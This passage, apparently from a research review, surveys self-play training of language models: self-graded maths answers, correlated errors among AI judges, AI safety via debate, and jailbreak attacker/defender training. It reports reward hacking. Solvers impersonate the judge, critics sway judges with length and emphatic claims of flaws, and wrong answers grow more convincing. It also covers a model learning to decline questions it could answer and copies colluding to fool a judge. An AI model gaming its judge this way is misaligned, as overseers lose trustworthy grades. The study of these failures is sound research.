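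Huang and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled maths problems, which is part of the comparison needed to isolate the effect of self-play. The model trained on human data did better on six of ten benchmarks and R-Zero did better on the other four, with no gap larger than 3.4 points. By this measure, self-written problems were nearly as good as human ones, but similar average scores don't show whether the two models have the same weaknesses.

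Researchers could test for these blind spots directly by training a new adversary to write problems, rewarding it when the self-play solver fails and a second solver succeeds. The second solver would have trained for just as long on human-written problems, so its success would show that a similar model can solve the problem. A verifier such as Python would keep wrong answer keys out of the results. Repeating the attack with the two solvers swapped would show whether self-play leaves more weaknesses or just different ones.

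An easier test needs no adversary. Researchers could take benchmark problems that both the self-play solver and its starting model answer correctly, and alter them without changing the required skill, for instance by rewording them, changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant detail. If the self-play solver then failed more often than its starting model, training would probably have made some of its concepts more brittle. Programming puzzles would suit this test well, because Python can recompute the answer to every altered version. Researchers would still need the comparison with human-written problems to tell whether self-play was the cause, since any intensive training on a narrow set of tasks might have the same effect.

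## Models that grade their own answers

A language model that grades its own answers has no exact check like the rules of Go, which determine who won. Without an answer key, it can only go by the question and the answer. It may make the same mistake in grading that it made in answering, and training will then reward the mistake.

### How a model becomes its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of requests and responses, plus 1,630 examples of how to score a response.

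In each round after that, a separate model wrote new requests in the style of the human ones, and the model in training wrote four responses to each. The model in training then scored each response out of five three times, and the team averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, unless they tied. The team then used direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The updated model wrote and graded the responses for the next round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which presents a later variant in which the model also grades its own grading, describes the process as a form of self-play.

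Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model's scores also agreed more closely with human rankings. But the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. This may be partly because the scoring instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for a correct answer.

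### A hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested self-grading on problems that have an answer key, but used the key only to check the results, not in training. The models came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, and the problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions with numerical answers.

In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then graded each answer, given the question, the final answer and a short explanation. Training paired answers the model had accepted with ones it had rejected for the same question, and favoured the accepted ones.

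Zhou ran this three times on a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,319 new questions. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. In longer, five-round runs, the judge still accepted about nine answers in ten and accuracy stayed flat.

The judge could have become more lenient, or the wrong answers more convincing. To find out, Zhou used the same untrained judge to grade answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 questions. The share of wrong answers it accepted (the false-positive rate) rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those from before, and were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

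A control experiment used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflated grades therefore came from using the judge as the reward.

### Where the gap comes from

Besides accepting wrong answers, the judge can reject correct ones, and the share of correct answers it rejects is its false-negative rate. Its pass rate combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts:

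pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

After training, the accuracy was 0.202, the false-positive rate 0.906 and the false-negative rate about 0.035. The gap is therefore 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.716. Zhou's main figure for the gap is slightly higher, at 0.735, because it averages three training runs, while the two error rates come from one run.

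The untrained model had an accuracy of 0.209 and a false-positive rate of 0.651, so by the same formula its gap was already about 0.51. Self-play widened the gap considerably, but roughly two-thirds of the final gap existed before training.

The formula also caps the gap at the share of answers that are wrong, because a false-positive rate can't exceed 1. When a model gets nearly everything right, the judge has few wrong answers to accept, so the gap can't be large.

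Zhou's headline result comes from an experiment that deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. With normal reasoning, the models got 76% to 88% of the questions right, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

The judge was still unreliable when the model reasoned normally. In one such run, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer of them. On harder problems, the large gap returned even with reasoning allowed. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and grade them itself. For a single program, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one was 0.20. When the program the judge rated highest of the 16 was chosen, the gap grew to 0.59, although the chosen programs were hardly more likely to work. No training took place, so selecting the answers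 a judge rates highest can be enough to expose its errors.

### Other judges make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have a different model grade the answers. Zhou used several models that had played no part in the training, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, to grade the answers from before and after self-play.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
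|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one training run. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-play. Using the panel as the training reward did not help either. The model learned to write answers that all three judges accepted, and the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the model's wrong answers to 85%.

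The panel is weak mainly because answers shaped to pass one judge also passed each of the others more often. Judges making errors on the same answers played a smaller part. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Overlap between their errors accounts for the other 8 percentage points.

Language models also share errors without self-play. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came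 from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much correlated errors reduce the information a panel provides. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together, the panel carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Their ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which used a different task, nine judges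 from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5.

Stronger judges do not remove the problem. In the same study by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and a majority vote among them was right 93% of the time, barely better than one judge. The cause is unclear, but reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain it, because the errors of three smaller models became slightly less correlated after the team trained them that way.

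The evidence is thinner for very difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, and all four got six of them wrong. The models were often confident in the errors they shared, but the sample is small and some of the questions may be faulty.

A second opinion from another language model is less useful to a developer than it seems. These studies also suggest that many of the judge's errors come from something other than self-play, because the models share them without having trained on each other's grades.

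### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading, and to accept only a match, worked much better than adding judges. On the 128-question sample, the false-positive rate was 0.012 with this method, compared with 0.719 when the instructions merely told the judge to solve the problem itself before giving a score. Seeing the answer it was grading seems to have influenced the judge's own calculation.

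The repair works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently. As long as the answer it is shown doesn't influence it, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. With the instruction to recalculate, its false-positive rate was ten times that, so the judge could not have been working independently.

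Zhou also used a stricter form of the repair as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the model's answer. After two rounds in each of three runs, the judge had accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the tests. The repair stopped the grades from inflating, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

These conditions favoured the repair, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model it graded, held to short answers, got only about 20% of the full test right. A model that grades itself in ordinary use would have no such advantage. In the coding experiment, answering first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own programs were wrong. The gap between the share of programs it passed and the share that were correct grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge,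 whose gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and a search kept those with the best combined score from a few visible tests and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests that the search did not use measured whether the programs worked.

One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4, although the two don't touch. The judge's explanation cited the line that caused this error as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and with the repair none did.

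The repair made things worse on a second task, reading durations written as text. The number of such programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's solution accepted badly written durations. In one run, the programs ended up passing exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution. The success on the first task may have been partly luck, since the judge solved that task in only one of three separate attempts.

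Gozel's study covers four small tasks, two of which showed no problem to repair, and the author has a commercial interest in the subject. It also tests selection, not training. But the failure follows directly from how the repair works, and it is the kind to expect in self-grading, where the writer and the judge are likely to share a misconception. The repair also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which excludes essays because they have no single answer for the judge to write down first.

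### How well the result holds up elsewhere

Zhou's study is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose substantially in three of five runs while accuracy stayed the same. The other two runs showed no inflation, so self-grading doesn't always cause it, at least over two rounds.

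Wang (2026) ran a more independent test in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and letting them write out their working. Separate judges, which did not change during training, graded the solutions without an answer key. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on the test questions never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The share of solutions the judges accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In one, it rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

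One accepted solution had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training that instead rewarded correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points but made no clear difference to the smaller model's.

Wang's results are less bleak than Zhou's in two ways. Within each model family, larger judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers that training produced. The errors also transferred less reliably. A Llama judge hardly ever accepted wrong answers that had got past the smallest Qwen judge, though it sometimes accepted those that had got past larger Qwen judges. This is also a single-author study of small models, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Still, it shows that grades can inflate when the judge is a separate model, so the failure does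 not require self-grading.

Models that grade their own answers can improve at first and then get worse with longer training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, much as in R-Zero. At first they did as well as models trained on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that evaluates its own solutions. Supplying the true answer for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. Such a small amount might not stop an attacker who adapts to it, since adding a small share of ring positions to KataGo's training stopped the old attack but not new ones.

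### Whether the player or the judge fails

In the closest parallel to the attack on KataGo, the judge takes KataGo's place and the model in training acts as the adversary, because it learns whatever gets past the judge. The model is also weak at the task itself. In Zhou's main experiment, it got a fifth of the questions right, yet its wrong answers got past a judge that could solve 93% of the questions. The errors also fooled other judges, as the ring attack sometimes worked on other Go programs, and they still worked after several repairs. Requiring the judge to answer each question first held up better than any of the Go defences when a model trained against that judge, but the test was short and used easy problems.

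But in Go, the player made the mistake and lost the game. Self-play made Zhou's model worse at grading, though it solved about as many problems as before. That is a serious problem for a developer who relies on the grades to measure progress, and for anyone who uses the model to check other people's work. It does not show that self-play left the model unable to answer a new type of question.

Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a judge's errors can also create a blind spot in the model it trains. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The judge, a separate model, accepted only answers it rated as almost certainly correct. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

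Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously got right, though it still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined.

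To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another set of a judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the 12 questions. The model declined 5% of new questions of this type when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

This is much closer to a blind spot in the player. The failures are concentrated in one type of question, average accuracy doesn't reveal them, and anyone can trigger them by asking that type of question. But the model fails by declining to answer, which is less dangerous and easier to notice than KataGo's confident blunders.

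A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that accepted errors carry over to new maths problems. The results probably differ because a convincing way of laying out a calculation can be reused on many problems, while a false fact about one capital is no use for another question. Yue and Vance did find that a judge's preference for longer answers spread to new questions.

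They also tested a form of self-grading. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times, and an answer it gave at least 20 times became the answer key. The models trained this way declined only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals, so self-grading largely avoided the blind spot that an outside judge had caused in this experiment. On average, these models did about as well overall as models trained with the real answer key. The votes were fixed before training, so the model could not gradually shift them in its own favour, as it can when it keeps grading itself during training.

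## Debate between copies of a model

In debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training makes each copy more likely to repeat what won. A judge that sees only a question and an answer has to find any mistake by itself, while a judge in a debate has the help of an opponent that gains by pointing the mistake out. Debate is closer to self-play in Go than self-grading is, because the opponent is again a copy of the player and improves along with it, but a debater still wins by persuading a judge.

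### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Both players see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and after a set number of turns a human judge decides which player gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, like Go. Both players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

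Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits. But if both players make their strongest point at every turn, the judge can decide from this one line of argument without seeing the others they might have followed.

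Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. When AlphaZero picks a move, only a player of about the same strength can tell whether it is the best one. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with its own best move, and the two can play on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. In this sense, AlphaZero already learns by debate, with the rules of Go as the judge.

The later attacks on Go programs show a weakness in the comparison, because a game between two copies is good evidence about a position only if the copies can play it well. When KataGo played both sides of the hand-built position that Black should always win, Black often lost. A novice watching one of those losses would count the score correctly but wrongly conclude that the position favors White.

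### What the argument for honesty assumes

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best way to win the debate is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

An example from mathematics shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

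Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect players and enough turns, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if solving them would take an extremely long time.

The proof works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. If Bob is a copy of Alice and has made the same counting mistake, he can't identify the error, and the judge accepts 170.

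The argument also depends on a judge who can be persuaded by good arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that a person who already believes a false statement may reject every argument against it. They concede that real players only approach perfect play, and that nobody had shown that near-perfect players would be honest. Giving both players the same weights keeps them evenly matched, so that neither can get away with lies the other is too weak to refute, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

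Irving and colleagues also worry that training could go in a cycle. Both players learn to be honest, and with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One player then returns to lying and wins for a while. This resembles KataGo's inexperience with rings, since in both cases the two sides' normal play removes the situations in which they would practice a skill. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to make models robust in general, and expected developers to need other methods for that.

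The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six bright pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one named in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players were untrained and chose pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge, a search used as a stand-in for near-perfect play.

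The lies that still worked mostly involved a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy, for example. The likely cause was a rule that let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. Even with strong players, the judge could therefore make errors that an opponent could cause on purpose, because the rules prevented the best reply.

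### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early test of debate as a training method, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against itself. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the parts of each story that they quoted. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, so the result may not apply when the judge can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters.

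Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using maths problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. "Reward hacking" means learning to exploit errors in whatever supplies the reward. In "RLAIF", or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward.

The team trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both sides. As the solver, the model writes a solution. As the critic, it reads that solution and writes a critique. It reasons privately in each role before writing. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges from the finished texts alone whether the solver's final answer is correct.

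For each debate, the team samples the judge's verdict eight times. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, so if six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. About half of each batch trains the model as solver and half as critic, and both halves update the same network.

In the baseline, the judge grades the solution without a critique. A reference run uses an answer key instead of the judge, so its rewards are exact. In the other runs, the team used the key only to measure results. When the judge solves the held-out problems itself, it gets about 67% right. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it.

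| Training | Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 0.747 |
| No critic | Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 |
| Exact rewards | Answer key | 1 | 0.773 |

Accuracy was 0.773 with exact rewards, 0.747 with debate and 0.726 with the judge alone. Relying on a fallible judge instead of exact rewards therefore lowered accuracy by 0.047, and debate recovered 0.021 of that, or about 45%.

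This percentage is uncertain because it is a fraction of a small gap. The 95% interval for debate's peak accuracy starts at about 0.737. If that were the true value and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is also too narrow, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for exact rewards comes from one run.

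### A judge that stays accurate

The team could find each method's peak accuracy only because it had an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop training, so how accuracy changes after the peak matters more than how high the peak is. Accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising, whereas with debate it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak.

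Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let *TP* be the number of correct answers accepted, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted and *FN* correct answers rejected. Then:

coefficient = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

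A hypothetical example shows how a rising reward can hide a judge that is getting worse. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The pass rate is 75%, and the correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answers' correctness is 0.63. Later, with the same number of correct answers, the judge accepts 68 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The pass rate has risen to 93%, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.25.

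Without a critic, the judge's coefficient declined steadily. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

In the baseline, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, impersonation did not become common, though the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called the problem flawed.

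Debate also slowed the solver's training, which may explain part of the difference. The team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter for stability, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly probably takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of solver examples would separate the effect of debate from the effect of slower training.

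The model's instructions had little influence. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it received, because it got no reward for agreeing. Even when the team told the solver to give wrong answers, training with the reward brought it back to about its usual peak accuracy.

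### A critic that wins by writing more

These results depended on limiting the critique's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed during training.

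Limiting the length of critiques prevented the collapse. The critic was asked for at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and received a penalty that grew with the excess. It could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game. Even in the successful runs, the critic sometimes used capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

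This failure deserves as much weight as the 45%. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a rule that keeps a debate under control can also exclude the argument that would expose a mistake, as with the bright pixels in 2018.

Length is also an easy trick to detect because it gave one side a large advantage, which showed up at once in the win rate. A trick that helped both sides equally could leave the win rate near its usual level while the judge got worse, and a developer without an answer key might not notice.

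Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used a weaker judge and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on a well-known collection of competition problems. The solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model had almost mastered them before training, and that this led Wells and colleagues to limit the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

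A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on how the rewards for different solutions compare. Suppose spurious objections cut the average score of correct solutions from 0.9 to 0.4 and that of wrong ones from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that weren't there and the judge accepted those claims, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

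### Whether the critic has to learn

If debate works mainly by giving the judge a second opinion, a fixed critic might do just as well as one that trains with the solver. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 coding problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated training by drawing a few solutions or critiques at random and selecting the one that did best with the judge, a method called best-of-N, where N is the number drawn.

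On the coding problems and the proofs, choosing the solution the judge rated highest could lower accuracy when there was no critique. Adding a critique reduced this effect, but choosing the most effective of ten critiques instead of a random one did not measurably change accuracy. For coding and puzzles, debate also beat a solver that had extra room to think, so the benefit did not come just from more text. For proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

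In DeepMind's preliminary runs, the solver did no better with a frozen critic than with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

The two methods probably differ because best-of-N starts afresh on every problem. A solver in training can learn a habit that works on thousands of problems, and Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot detect such habits. There is some evidence that persuasive habits spread this way. In DeepMind's experiment, rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from the answer key did. The team suggests this is because a judge's errors may be much the same on every problem, while the mathematics varies.

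A solver that trains against a frozen critic and judge is in much the same position as the adversary that trained against a frozen KataGo. If the solver can find a weakness in the frozen critic, training the critic is a defence. The arms race in Go used the same kind of defence, and new attackers still succeeded.

A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding problems and visual puzzles, again without training. In each pair, the stronger model wrote both the solution and the critique, and the weaker one judged. In this version, the critic could agree with the solution.

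Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. The gain was 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. In one of these pairs, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

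Further rounds of argument made almost no difference in the three successful pairs. A reply from the solver helped in DeepMind's experiment, but only after the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length.

### What a blind spot would be in a debate

One kind of blind spot would be an argument that neither copy produces. For example, the critic might not point out the solver's mistake because both copies have the misunderstanding that caused it. If the judge then accepts the answer, training makes the mistake more likely.

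Even before any debate training, a critic can endorse a wrong answer from a copy of itself. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics made this mistake more often than they invented a flaw in a correct answer. The critic was the same model as the solver, so shared misunderstandings may be part of the reason, but a critic could also miss an error because it is hard to find.

Debate training changes this, because the critic soon learns to object to nearly everything. But an objection to the wrong step may not lead the judge to the real mistake. If the critic finds the real mistake in only one attempt in 1,000, it rarely earns the reward that would teach it to look there again. The problem is then narrow coverage, as with KataGo's rings. DeepMind found signs that its critics could have caught more mistakes. In a separate experiment, the team used the answer key to reward a model directly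 for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the model learned to do this reasonably well.

The other kind would arise if both copies learned that the judge will accept a certain argument. A zero-sum game offers some protection, since each side gains by exposing the other's tricks, but only if the judge can be persuaded. DeepMind also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it. Progress was slow, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. If a judge cannot be persuaded to drop a false belief, the solver does best by agreeing with it and the critic gains nothing by attacking it, so self-play would teach both copies not to challenge the error.

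A critic that only attacks can help when the judge would accept a wrong answer, but not when the judge would reject a correct one, as happened with the capitals of former states. DeepMind's main experiment included no defense of the solution after the critique, so a solver could learn to avoid a correct answer that is easy to attack and hard to defend in advance.

The protection also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two copies that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. To study a related danger, Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out to build models that deliberately debate badly on certain topics. If the critic held back on a topic in this way, the debate would have a deliberately created blind spot.

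### The missing outside debater

None of these studies trained a new debater against a finished, frozen model that had learned by debate.

In the nearest test, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver and critics both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. But all of these opponents came from the same training run and probably had most of the same habits. Arnesen and colleagues also measured their debaters' strength against other versions from their own training.

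In the two experiments with the answer key, DeepMind trained new critics against a frozen solver, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been through the team's debate training. The team rewarded those critics for correct verdicts, not for beating the solver.

For a proper test, researchers could freeze the critic and the judge at the end of debate training, then train a new solver that earns a reward only when it wins with an answer that the answer key marks wrong. They could then run the same attack on an equally capable critic that had never trained against a copy of itself, to see whether self-play had left extra blind spots.

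A successful attack would still be weaker evidence than KataGo's losses, because developers discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer. A gap in the critic does lasting harm only if it caused the solver to learn something wrong. Researchers would therefore also need to attack the finished solver, using an adversary that writes problems, like the one suggested for solvers that train on their own problems.

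## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

An attacker writes inputs meant to make a model misbehave, whereas a critic in a debate looks for mistakes in an answer that another copy of the model has already written. Developers can train an attacker and a defender together, so that the attacker keeps finding failures and the defender keeps learning to resist them.

Training an attacker against a defender directly rewards finding blind spots. The attacker does best when it finds an input that works every time, whereas a proposer in Absolute Zero earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always fails. But the method resembles the nine-round arms race in Go, after which new adversaries could still beat KataGo.

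### One round of attack and defence

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a small version of the method. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A single model plays both attacker and defender, much as one network plays both colours in Go. Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters this way, each in a few hours on four graphics processors.

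The attacks are jailbreaks, requests worded to get help that a model should refuse to give. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. Half of each kind go straight to the defender. The attacker rewrites the others, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The harmless requests are essential because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

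The attacker and the defender both reason privately before they write. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.

The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and loses that amount otherwise. The attacker's rewards are the reverse. If both amounts are 1, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on each harmful request and 0 on each harmless one, an average of 1 if the two are equally common. A defender that refuses the harmful requests and answers the others safely averages 2.

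The attacker could still cheat by turning a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse. It therefore receives an extra reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten request the same label as the original, and a penalty otherwise. Training then updates the shared weights using both roles' rewards. The program scales each role's rewards separately, which Liu and colleagues found important for a model learning two opposing roles.

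### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this game in which a judge scores an unsafe response −1 and a safe one 0 or more, and a plain refusal always counts as safe. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

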